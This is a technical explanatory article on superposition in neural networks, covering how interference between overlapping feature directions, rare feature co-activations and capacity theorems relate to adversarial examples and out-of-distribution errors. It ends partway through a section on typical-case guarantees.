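# Rare feature combinations as a cause of errors in networks that use superposition

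## Features, superposition and interference

A neural network layer uses superposition when it represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal numbers. Superposition would explain how a network of modest width can represent a very large number of properties, provided that only a few are present at a time. However, properties that share dimensions can interfere with one another. Some researchers suspect that this interference causes errors in otherwise accurate networks, such as when a tiny, deliberate change to an image flips a classifier's answer, or when a network that does well on data like its training data fails on unfamiliar kinds of input. If they are right, the riskiest inputs are those that combine properties in ways that were rare or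 absent in training.

### Features as directions

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the activation vector. The length of this vector, d, is the dimension of the layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the d-dimensional space of activation vectors. "Is in French" might be a feature in a language model, and "contains a floppy ear" a feature in an image classifier. A feature's activation is a single number that measures how strongly the feature is present in a particular input.

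This is a working definition, and nobody has a fully satisfactory one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They wrote with the last one in mind but did not insist on it.

A representation is linear if the activation vector h is a weighted sum of feature directions:

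h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its activation. The activations may depend on the input in complicated ways, but h must be a linear function of the activations.

The claim that networks work like this is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version looks false; Engels and colleagues, for instance, found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, although a feature can look linear or not depending on how the researcher defines it. For example, Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on records of Othello games, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted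 sum of the activation vector's entries. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The account of interference below starts from the linear sum, so it can be right only where that approximation holds.

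### More features than dimensions

Let N be the number of features. If N is no larger than d, their directions can all be at right angles to one another. If N is larger than d, at least two directions must overlap, meaning that their inner product is not zero. This second case is superposition, and it is easy to find at the output of ordinary networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and that the language model Llama 3 8B maps 4,096 dimensions to a vocabulary of more than 128,000 items. Superposition is harder to identify in inner layers because nobody has a list of the true features to count.

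The overlaps can be small because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. But the number of possible feature combinations grows much faster than the number of features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sets out an ordering in which there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. With 1,000 features, of which at most three are active at once, there are about 167 million patterns. A training set can therefore include every feature many times and still leave out most combinations.

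To see what a combination does, take the readout of feature j, the value that comes from projecting h on the direction vⱼ. Assume that every direction has length 1. Substituting the weighted sum for h gives

rⱼ = vⱼ · h = Σᵢ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ) = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

because vⱼ · vⱼ is 1. The readout equals the feature's own activation plus a sum over the other active features, each contributing its activation times its overlap with j. That sum is the interference. Inactive features have activation zero and drop out, so the same set of directions can be harmless on one input and troublesome on another.

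*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula without assuming unit length and allows the next layer to read along a direction other than vⱼ. The feature's activation is then multiplied by the inner product of the readout direction with vⱼ, and the interference depends on the other features' overlaps with the readout direction. A well-chosen readout can shrink the interference, but no linear readout can remove it for all N features at once, because a map that passes through d dimensions cannot return N independent values.

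### Filtering with a threshold

A network applies a non-linear function between its linear steps, so it can modify the raw readout before passing it on. This function is very often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Combined with a bias, a learned constant added first, the ReLU acts as a threshold. If the bias is −θ, with θ positive, the output for feature j is ReLU(rⱼ − θ). When the feature is absent, its readout is only interference, so the output is exactly zero as long as the interference does not exceed θ.

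Suppose that feature j has an overlap of 0.1 with each of its neighbours, that active features have activation 1, and that θ is 0.25. One active neighbour produces interference of 0.1 and two produce 0.2, both of which the ReLU removes. Three produce 0.3, of which 0.05 gets through, so the next layer receives a faint signal for a property that the input does not have. With eight, the false signal is 0.55, although the overlaps have not changed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) observe in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a negative bias works only while the total interference stays bounded, and that someone who can coordinate many small activations can push the total past the bias.

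The effect of an overlap also depends on its sign. When a feature is absent, a negative overlap pushes its readout below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero however large the interference is. This is why *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) singles out positive inner products as the harmful kind. But when a feature is present, negative interference weakens its signal and can cancel it, so that the network misses the feature.

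Raising θ until all interference disappears would also weaken real signals, because the bias is subtracted from them too. In the example, a feature with a true activation of 0.2 and no interference would be set to zero. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained models had a slight negative bias, which removed some interference, and larger weights, which made up for the lost signal.

### Why sparsity makes the trade worthwhile

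Features are sparse when only a few are active on any one input. Sparsity makes superposition worthwhile because training minimises average loss, which weights each kind of input by its frequency. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the layer stores only the difference h = a₁ − a₂. The network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both outputs are exactly right when at most one feature is active. When both are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and the network outputs 0 for both, as if neither were active.

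If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, both are active with probability p². The squared error is 2 when both are active, so the average error is 2p². Without superposition, the network would store one feature perfectly and always report the other as absent, for an average error of p. Superposition has the lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, its average error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 without superposition, and the readout explains about 99% of the variance of each feature. Despite this low average error, the network misses both features on every input that contains both, which is one input in 10,000.

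The argument also holds when the two features are not independent. If they occur together with probability q, the average error of sharing is 2q, which is lower than the error of dropping one feature whenever q is less than half of p. If the features never occur together in training, sharing causes no error there, however common each one is, but if they always occur together, the network does better to drop one. In the readout formula, the average error from an overlap depends on its size and on how often the interfering features are present, a point that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes for sparse features generally.

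Training should therefore make features overlap mainly when they seldom occur together, and in small models it does. Elhage and colleagues found that features which tend to occur together take perpendicular directions when there is room, while features which exclude one another tend to overlap, negatively where possible. Their example is an image classifier that might have one group of features for animals, such as fur, ears and eyes, and another for buildings, such as corners, windows and doors. A network trained on such images could keep the directions for fur and eyes well apart but let fur overlap with windows. Fur and windows would each be common in the training data, but an input containing both would be a rare co-activation, meaning a set of features active together that seldom or never occurs together in that data.

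### The reconstruction model

Most of the controlled experiments on superposition use a small model from Elhage and colleagues, or a variant of it. The input x is a synthetic list of N feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The model compresses x to d numbers, with d smaller than N, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

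W is a matrix with d rows and N columns, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The second step uses the transpose of the same matrix, so each feature's readout direction is its own storage direction. Written out for a single feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

which is the readout formula with a threshold on top. Training minimises the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over the training inputs, where the weight Iᵢ stands for the importance of feature i.

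Without the ReLU, the best the model can do is keep the d most important features and ignore the rest. With the ReLU, the loss splits into separate terms for inputs with no active feature, one active feature, two, and so on, each weighted by how often such inputs occur. When features are rarely active, performance on inputs with several active features therefore has little effect on the average loss. For example, if there are 20 features, each active 1% of the time, about 98.3% of inputs have at most one active feature, 1.6% have two, and 0.1% have three or more.

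The model also permits an exact measure of superposition. A column of W has length close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not, so the sum of all squared entries of W (its squared Frobenius norm) roughly counts the represented features. Dividing by d gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition. Elhage and colleagues stress that it is much less certain which results carry over to real networks. The toy model has a known list of features, and its only task is to store them.

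### Attacks and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer, even though the correct answer has not changed. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change allowed. It may limit the change to each pixel, for instance to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or the length of the whole change as a vector.

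Attackers with access to the network usually find such changes using the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving each input value up or down by the full budget according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually succeeds more often. It takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the input back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. In adversarial training, the standard defence, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and has the network learn from them alongside ordinary data. Gorton and Lewis suggest, as an intuition rather than a derivation, that ordinary training lowers average interference, while adversarial training lowers the greatest interference an attacker can cause.

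An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training distribution makes very unlikely. It can occur without an attacker and may look nothing like any training example, whereas an adversarial image can look identical to an ordinary photograph. The superposition hypothesis links the two because both can activate combinations of features that are rare in training. Stevinson and colleagues argue that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but that an adversary can activate features "in combinations natural data never produces". Elhage and colleagues had already found that their toy models became easier to attack as superposition increased.

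Testing this in a trained network requires knowing which features are active, and researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out. An SAE is a second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few of them. These directions are estimates of the network's features. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can split one feature of the network into several, and that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A count of active SAE features is therefore weaker evidence than a count of active features in a toy model.

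A corrupted readout also need not cause a wrong answer, since later layers may not depend on the affected feature. The formula shows only how an error could start. Interference should stay harmless under two conditions: few features are active, and they are active in familiar combinations. One condition can hold without the other, as five features arranged in a pentagon will show. Do networks that use superposition actually make errors when these conditions fail?

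## Too many active features, or the wrong combination

Researchers often describe the inputs that superposition makes dangerous with a single phrase, such as "out-of-distribution combinations of features". The phrase covers three departures from the training data that work differently:

- Crowding: the input activates more features than training inputs usually did.
- Rare co-activation: the input activates an ordinary number of features, but ones that seldom or never occurred together in training.
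- Diffuse change: the input alters a great many features at once, each by an amount too small to count as activating it.

Shi and colleagues give a small example in which only the number of active features matters, not which ones are active. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has the same overlap, −0.5, and no pair is worse than another. If one feature is active, its readout equals its activation, and the ReLU sets the other two to zero. If two are active with activation 1, interference reduces each readout to 0.5, but both still register and the third stays at zero. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and the layer holds the same activation vector as it would with no active features.

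Elhage and colleagues explain how a small change spread across many features can cause an error even when the same features remain clearly active. With superposition, the weights that connect the inputs of their toy model to its first output look something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where every ε comes from an overlap between features. An attacker can therefore raise that output by slightly raising the features with a positive ε and slightly lowering those with a negative one.

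Evidence about one kind of departure does not automatically apply to another. The attacks that Elhage and colleagues and Gorton and Lewis ran on toy models spread changes across many features. *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, by Wilkinson and Anley, instead proposes inputs with rare co-activation, in which several seemingly unrelated features are plainly present and together trigger a feature that is absent.

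### Five features in two dimensions

A simple example of rare co-activation uses five features, A to E, whose directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.309. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.809.

Elhage and colleagues obtained this arrangement by training a model on five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs. It was hard to find by gradient descent, so they fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The numbers below are calculated from an idealised version of this geometry, not measured in a trained network. Active features have activation 1 unless stated otherwise. The threshold is 0.309, the lowest value at which one active feature cannot trigger its neighbours.

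| Active features | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D | Output E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, with activation 0.618 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.191 | 1.309 | 0.191 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature active alone comes out at 0.691 because the threshold subtracts 0.309, a loss that trained models make up with larger weights. When the neighbours A and B are active together, each adds 0.309 to the other's readout. This offsets the threshold, so the network recovers both exactly.

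When A and C are active instead, each subtracts 0.809 from the other's readout. This leaves both at 0.191, below the threshold, so the network misses them. B, which lies between them, receives 0.309 from each. Its readout is 0.618, which is above the threshold, so the network reports B although it is absent.

A better decoder would not help, because the sum of the directions of A and C is exactly 0.618 times the direction of B:

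v_A + v_C = 2 cos 72° · v_B ≈ 0.618 v_B

The layer therefore holds the same vector for "A and C" as for "B at activation 0.618", and no later computation can distinguish them from that vector alone. This is only true because features have graded strengths. If every feature were either 0 or 1, B could never have an activation of 0.618, and a decoder that used the vector's length could identify the pair, though the simple threshold would still get it wrong.

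The example also shows that errors can depend on which features are active as well as how many. The network fails when only A and C are active, but when B is active too, it detects all three, although it distorts their strengths. When all five features are active, their directions cancel, and the network fails because too many are active at once, as in the triangle.

Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours and five are not, so half of all pairs fail. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 0.1% of inputs contain two or more active features, and about one input in 2,000 contains a failing pair. Multiplying the outputs by 1.447 restores a lone feature to 1. With that correction, the average squared error, summed over the five features, is about 0.0013. A network that stored two features perfectly and always output 0 for the other three would have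 an average error of 0.03, more than twenty times as much.

More than four-fifths of the 0.0013 comes from the failing pairs, so they do affect training. But a pentagon always has five failing pairs, so moving the features around changes only which pairs fail. If some pairs occur more often than others, the average loss is lowest when the features in the frequent pairs are neighbours. This fits what Elhage and colleagues saw in small models, where features that occurred together lay close to one another if there was no room to make them perpendicular.

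If the only pairs in the training data were A with B, B with C, and so on around the pentagon, the network would detect the right features on every training input and on every test input from the same source. It would fail only on the other five pairs, which never appeared in training, even though each individual feature appeared often.

### From five features to 100,000

Five features in two dimensions have large overlaps, but real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a typical overlap is small. A second idealised calculation suggests that the problem disappears in such layers for most combinations of features, but not all.

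Suppose a network stores N = 100,000 features in d = 1,000 dimensions, with directions chosen at random. Active features have activation 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The overlap of two random directions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d, or about 0.032. If s randomly chosen features are active, their contributions to another feature's readout partly cancel, and the typical disturbance is √(s/d). For ten features this is 0.1, far below the threshold. The chance that ten random features push a given readout past 0.5 is about 3 in 10 million.

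Ten active features do more harm if they are the ones most aligned with a given target. Among 100,000 random directions, the ten most aligned each overlap with the target by roughly 0.12 to 0.14. These overlaps are all positive, so they don't cancel, and together they add about 1.25 to the target's readout. The top four alone add about 0.52, which is enough to make the target fire. A random set of ten active features would include those four about once in 2 × 10¹⁶ inputs, so a training set would practically never contain them together.

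Wilkinson and Anley count an attack as successful only if the total interference exceeds the largest single activation. About eight chosen features would meet this stricter standard here.

Crowding needs no choice of features at all. The expected number of false signals across the whole layer is N times the chance that one readout crosses the threshold, and it climbs steeply with the number of active features:

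| Random active features | Typical disturbance of one readout | Expected false signals in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 620 |

Increasing the number of active features from 10 to 20 raises the layer's rate of false signals from about one in every 35 inputs to 20 per input. The disturbance to a single readout hardly changes, but it affects 100,000 readouts.

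The directions in a trained network are not random, and a better arrangement might protect the network. Training can move overlap from one pair of directions to another, but it can hardly reduce the total below that of random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of N(N − d)/d on the total squared overlap of N directions of length 1. For these values of N and d, the average squared overlap of a pair is at least 0.00099, and random directions already average about 0.001.

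It could still trim the largest overlaps, which the attacker exploits by choosing those four features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note on toy models, contains a hint that this happens. When each feature was active on only 0.1% of inputs, there seemed to be a limit on the size of the overlaps. In the ideal case, every overlap in the example would have the same size, about 0.031, and an attacker would need sixteen features that overlap positively with the target instead of four. That is harder, but sixteen is still a tiny fraction of the 100,000 features.

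Training may also confine interference to small groups of features. Elhage and colleagues found toy models whose features formed separate clusters, such as pentagons or opposite pairs, at right angles to one another. In a pentagon, only two other features can add to a given feature's readout. In an opposite pair, the partner can only lower the readout, so it can't falsely make the feature look active. But a pentagon holds only 2.5 features per dimension, and the example has 100, far more than could fit in such clusters.

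Ten features picked at random from 100,000 have almost certainly never been active together before, yet in this calculation they disturb a readout by only about 0.1. When directions are random, an unseen combination is no more likely to cause an error than a seen one. Rare combinations cause errors only if someone searches for features that happen to be aligned, or if training has placed the large overlaps between features that were never active together in the data, as in the pentagon.

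### The hypothesis as an argument

Wilkinson and Anley, who wrote their draft at the security company NCC Group, state most of the reasoning behind the hypothesis openly. With the storage of features made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. Networks store many sparse features in overlapping directions, so active features interfere with one another.
2. Training penalises the interference from a combination of features only as often as that combination occurs.
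3. Some combinations that are rare or absent in training interfere strongly.
4. Attackers or changed conditions produce inputs with those combinations.

If all four are true, the network will misread features on such inputs and give wrong answers whenever its output depends on the misread features.

The claim about storage is well established in toy models and at output layers with more classes than dimensions. For the inner layers of a trained network, it is partly an inference. One common piece of evidence is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Shi and colleagues show that polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the features still don't interfere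 because their directions remain perpendicular. Varying the amount of superposition in a real network would directly test whether it causes errors, but Gorton and Lewis report that they had no way to do this.

Training can reduce interference between two features even if they never occur together, because one feature alone can cause an error. When only feature i is active, the output for feature j is ReLU(vᵢ · vⱼ − θ). If their overlap, vᵢ · vⱼ, exceeds the threshold θ, the network falsely reports j every time i appears. If "fur" had such an overlap with "window", for example, the network would report windows in ordinary pictures of cats, and training would quickly correct the fault. Wilkinson and Anley argue that unseen combinations cause no errors during training, so there is little signal to reduce their interference. This claim is too broad because it overlooks the errors that a single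 feature can cause.

This correction doesn't prevent errors from two kinds of overlap. A negative overlap causes errors only when both features are active, and positive overlaps below the threshold do so only when several add up. Both happen in the pentagon's failing pairs. The negative overlap between A and C hides them, and their small positive overlaps with B add up to make B fire.

The most direct evidence on whether trained models put large overlaps on missing combinations comes from Olah and colleagues. They trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features each. Every input activated two random features from one set, so features from different sets never occurred together. The overlaps between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. The hypothesis predicts such large overlaps. But if two features with a large negative overlap did occur together,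 they would largely cancel, so the model would be more likely to miss features than to detect absent ones. Olah and colleagues call the work very preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in it.

Stevinson and colleagues found a related pattern in small classifiers with seven classes and two hidden dimensions. Classes whose inputs were active in pairs during training took perpendicular directions, while the remaining angles differed between training runs. Training therefore protected the familiar combinations but did not consistently make the unfamiliar ones worse.

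A large overlap on a missing combination may also be permanently harmless, because some combinations are missing from the training data because they are impossible. A note on memorisation in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, gives the example of a network that stores particular sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Two of these sequences cannot occur at once, so they cannot interfere. Only combinations that are absent from training but possible in the world can cause errors. Toy models cannot show how common these are, because the experimenter decides which combinations are possible.

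### Who controls the features?

The claim that attackers or changed conditions produce the harmful combinations is the hardest to defend. In the reconstruction model, the input is the list of feature values, so an attacker can set each one directly. But an attacker on an image classifier controls pixels, and one on a language model controls words. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that several layers and non-linearities lie between an image's pixels and the representation where the interference occurs.

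Part of the difficulty is that an image can have fewer values than a layer has features. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if a layer represents 10,000 features, an attacker cannot set them all independently, even with complete freedom over every pixel. Features also depend on many of the same pixels, so a change that raises one will usually move others, and the overlaps of those others may cancel the intended effect. But the attacker does not need to control every feature. In the calculation with random directions, four suitable features are enough, and there are 100,000 possible targets.

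The explanation has a more serious problem when the change to the image must be imperceptible. Suppose an attacker wants to trigger a target by activating "window", "door" and two other features in a photograph of a cat. If changing each pixel by two brightness steps can fully activate the window feature in a picture without a window, then that feature is already responding to an adversarial example. Explaining adversarial examples by rare co-activation would then be circular, because the co-activation would itself depend on an adversarial example.

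A diffuse change avoids this circularity, because no feature has to be fully active. Gorton and Lewis add that the attack can work layer by layer. Small changes to many features create some false activations in one layer, these become inputs to the next, and the attacker can exploit the overlaps there as well. If so, the attacker does not have to produce the whole harmful combination in the pixels, because interference in earlier layers supplies part of it. A diffuse change that grows as it passes through the network is therefore the more plausible explanation for imperceptible attacks.

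Rare co-activation better fits another kind of attack, in which the features are visibly present in the input. For example, an attacker who cannot alter the pixels of a robot's camera might still arrange an odd set of objects in front of it. Wilkinson and Anley focus on this kind of attack and do not claim to explain ordinary adversarial perturbations. They built such inputs for a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

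An attacker can put almost any words side by side in a language model's input, but the features of those words will not necessarily interfere. A transformer, the usual architecture for these models, keeps a separate activation vector for each token, and features interfere only if they are in the same vector. The attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, must first bring them into one vector. Wilkinson and Anley identify this as an obstacle to real attacks on transformers.

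Changed conditions raise a different difficulty, because no attacker is searching for aligned features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that perturbations that exploit superposition generally lie off the data manifold, the region of input space that natural data occupies, because natural data does not activate features in the required combinations. This supports the account of attacks but fits poorly with the idea that the same combinations explain failures on unfamiliar natural inputs. A camera moved to a new city will record new combinations, but these are still combinations of things that exist, and nobody has selected them for how their features overlap in the network.

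Natural failures of this kind therefore require more than novelty. The new conditions may bring together features that training had allowed to overlap strongly, such as fur and windows in a classifier whose training images showed animals only outdoors. They may also cause crowding by activating too many features at once, as when a model trained on photographs of single objects is given a cluttered room. Researchers can in principle tell these causes apart, because rare co-activation should cause errors even when the number of active features is normal, while crowding should cause them even when every pair of features is familiar.

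A successful attack does not prove interference. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and note that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. In a network with several weaknesses, that one may be unrelated to overlapping features.

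## What capacity theorems promise, and for which inputs

Several theorems give the number of features that a layer can store or compute with before interference causes errors. Such a theorem rules out errors on rare combinations only if it covers the inputs that contain them. A layer can therefore be well within one theorem's limit and still fail on inputs that an attacker would choose.

### Three kinds of guarantee

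The strongest capacity theorems give a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every input with at most s active features, however rare the combination. Typical-case guarantees are weaker: they either give a high probability of no error when the active features are drawn at random or limit the average error over all inputs.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues define a worst-case standard and contrast it with the average-case standard that suits the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The worst-case standard requires every readout to be within ε of the feature's true value on every input, while the average-case standard requires the outputs after a ReLU to be close to the true values only on average.

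A bound on average error limits how common complete failures can be. It still allows a network to fail completely on rare inputs, such as those containing both of the features that share a single dimension.

Rare co-activation would be harmless in a network that met the worst-case standard for as many active features as natural inputs usually have. Only crowding and diffuse changes could still cause interference errors.

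### What compressed sensing guarantees

Compressed sensing is a branch of signal processing that studies how to recover a long, sparse list of numbers from a much shorter list of weighted sums. Superposition poses the same problem. The long list, a, holds N feature activations, at most s of which are non-zero. The short list is the activation vector h = Va, where the columns of the matrix V are the feature directions.

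Many results in this field use a V with random directions. Once V has the right property, the guarantee covers every sparse list, including one that an attacker picks after studying V.

That property is restricted isometry. V has it at order k, with a constant δ below 1, if

(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Va‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every list a with at most k non-zero entries. In other words, V roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse list. Suppose this holds at order 2s, and take two different lists with at most s active features each. Their difference has at most 2s non-zero entries, so V cannot map it to zero, and the two lists must produce different activation vectors. An ideal decoder that checked every sparse list could always find the right one.

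The pentagon lacks this property at order 3, because the list A + C − 0.618B has three non-zero entries and its activation vector is zero. "A and C" and "B at 0.618" therefore have the same activation vector, so no decoder can tell them apart.

Random directions almost always have the property once d exceeds a constant times s ln(N/s). If δ is small enough, the decoder can replace the exhaustive search with ℓ1 minimisation, which picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce h.

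A network layer normally uses a much simpler readout. It projects h onto one direction at a time and applies a threshold. The coherence μ, which is the largest absolute overlap between any two directions, limits the interference in this readout. If s features are active with activation 1, the interference is at most sμ, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer on every such input as long as sμ is below 0.5.

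For 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, μ is about 0.2, so this argument guarantees correct readouts for only two active features. The true limit is not much higher, since in the earlier calculation four well-chosen features triggered an absent one.

The coherence of random directions is about √(4 ln N / d), so the argument requires d to be at least 16s² ln N. For ten active features out of 100,000, that is about 18,000 dimensions. A better proof would not remove the s² factor. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of features, using random directions and a fixed threshold. It proves that the layer needs a number of dimensions proportional to s² log N to be correct on every input, but only s log N for random inputs. The requirements differ because interference can grow in proportion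 to s when the active features are chosen to interfere, but grows in proportion to √s when they are random.

A sophisticated decoder helps most against inputs that are chosen rather than random. Li and colleagues note that on typical random inputs, ℓ1 minimisation needs about 2s ln N dimensions when N is vastly larger than s, and a simple threshold on each readout needs about the same.

The guarantees also differ when there is noise. If h contains a small error, ℓ1 minimisation can be adapted so that the error in the recovered list is at most a constant times the length of the error in h. If the list is only approximately sparse, the bound gains a term proportional to the sum of the smaller entries, divided by √s. An attacker can make this term large by changing many entries slightly.

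With the same 100,000 directions, if every feature that overlaps positively with some target rises by 0.0004, these roughly 50,000 features together add about 0.5 to the target's readout, which is enough to reach the threshold. An ideal decoder would do no better, because the parts of the 50,000 directions perpendicular to the target nearly cancel, so h changes by almost exactly half of the target's own direction. A decoder that favors sparse explanations would therefore output the target at half strength.

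### Random weights or random inputs?

The theorems so far mostly concern storage, but a network must also compute with the features it stores. The basic task that Hänni and colleagues study is to compute the AND of every pair of N features, where each feature is 0 or 1 and at most s are active. The obvious network uses one neuron per pair, or about N²/2 neurons.

Their construction needs far fewer neurons. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron responds only when at least two of its features are active. To detect whether features i and j are both active, the readout averages the neurons connected to both. A few of these neurons may respond when only one of the two is active, because they are also connected to a third active feature. When few features are active, such neurons are a small minority and have little effect on the average.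 For fixed s and error, the required width grows roughly as √N, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

Small errors could still build up over many layers. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with error-correction layers. An error-correction layer first reads every feature. For each active feature, it writes +1 or −1 to about √(d/s) randomly chosen neurons, and then it rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding can fail in two ways:

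- Interference errors: small readout errors from many features add up in one neuron and move it too far from the correct whole number. The rounding tolerates a shift of less than one third.
- Collision errors: several active features write to the same neuron, and their sum falls outside the range from −2 to 2.

To control interference errors, the proof requires the incoming readout error to be below a multiple of d^(1/4) / (N^(1/2) s^(1/4)). To limit collisions, it requires s to be below d^(1/3). If both conditions hold, the layer's output error is about √(s/d), up to logarithmic factors. The multiple in the first condition has no stated value, so the theorem does not give a safe number of active features for any particular network.

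With these layers, a network of width roughly N^(2/3)s² can compute very deep logical circuits, provided that at most s features are active at every step, not just at the input.

The appendix defines this result formally for a fixed input, with only the network's weights random. The probability of failure is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than any power of 1/N. Hänni and colleagues point out that the guarantee therefore applies even to an input produced adversarially, as long as the weights were chosen at random. The main text states the result for "all but a negligible fraction of inputs", which sounds like a guarantee only for typical inputs.

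This guarantee does not cover attackers, who usually see the network before choosing the input. Only a tiny share of the possible weights fail on any given input, but an attacker can search for an input on which the network's actual weights fail.

If s is a fixed number, a counting argument gives a worst-case guarantee. There are fewer than N^s inputs with exactly s active features. If each input fails for less than a fraction 1/N^(s+1) of the possible weights, then less than 1/N of the weights fail on even one of these inputs, so almost every choice of weights works on all of them. Hänni and colleagues extend the argument to values of s that grow no faster than a power of log N. If s grows as a power of d, there are too many inputs for this argument, and the guarantee covers only inputs that do not depend on the weights.

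This fits the result of Li and colleagues. When s is fixed, s and s² differ only by a constant factor, so protecting every input takes few extra resources, but it takes many more when s grows with the size of the network.

### When a third feature becomes active

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives an even more explicit worst-case guarantee, but its main construction allows at most two active features. It computes M chosen ANDs with a number of neurons proportional to √M log M. The construction uses random codes and can occasionally produce a faulty network, so the builder tests every pair of features and starts again if any test fails. The finished network is deterministic and correct on every input with at most two active features.

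One part of this construction relies heavily on the limit of two. Some features, which Adler and Shavit call "super heavy", take part in more than √M of the ANDs. Each one activates a fixed fraction of the neurons in its part of the network. If two of them are active together, they activate so many neurons that the network would output true for many ANDs that are false.

To prevent this, the network has a detector that responds when two super-heavy features are active. It sends a strong negative signal that turns off all the ANDs combining a super-heavy feature with a lightly used one. This is safe when the two super-heavy features are the only active ones, because no lightly used feature is active and these ANDs should all be off anyway. A separate part of the network handles ANDs between two super-heavy features.

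If a third, lightly used feature is also active, its AND with one of the super-heavy features may be true. The network misses it because the detector, which protects against false signals, has turned that AND off. One additional feature is therefore enough to cause an error, even if its direction is not unusually close to any other.

Adler and Shavit also describe an extension to s active features, which increases the required network size by a factor of order s·2^s·log N. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, the factor is about 10,000 for ten active features and 21 million for twenty. The guarantee again covers only inputs with up to the chosen number of active features.

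Accepting some errors does not raise the limit on capacity by much. Adler and Shavit proved that, for the tasks they study, a layer with d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features if each parameter has a fixed number of bits. The limit has the same form for networks that may be wrong on a constant fraction, below one half, of a suitable set of inputs. The number of features that a layer can store without computing them may grow exponentially with d.

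### Rare inputs that cause many errors

Typical-case guarantees can differ even for the same network and the same random inputs. Li and colleagues studied a single layer of threshold units with random Gaussian feature directions. In each input, exactly s of the N features are active, chosen uniformly at random. To compute the AND of each pair of features, the layer adds their two readouts and outputs true if the sum exceeds a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is.

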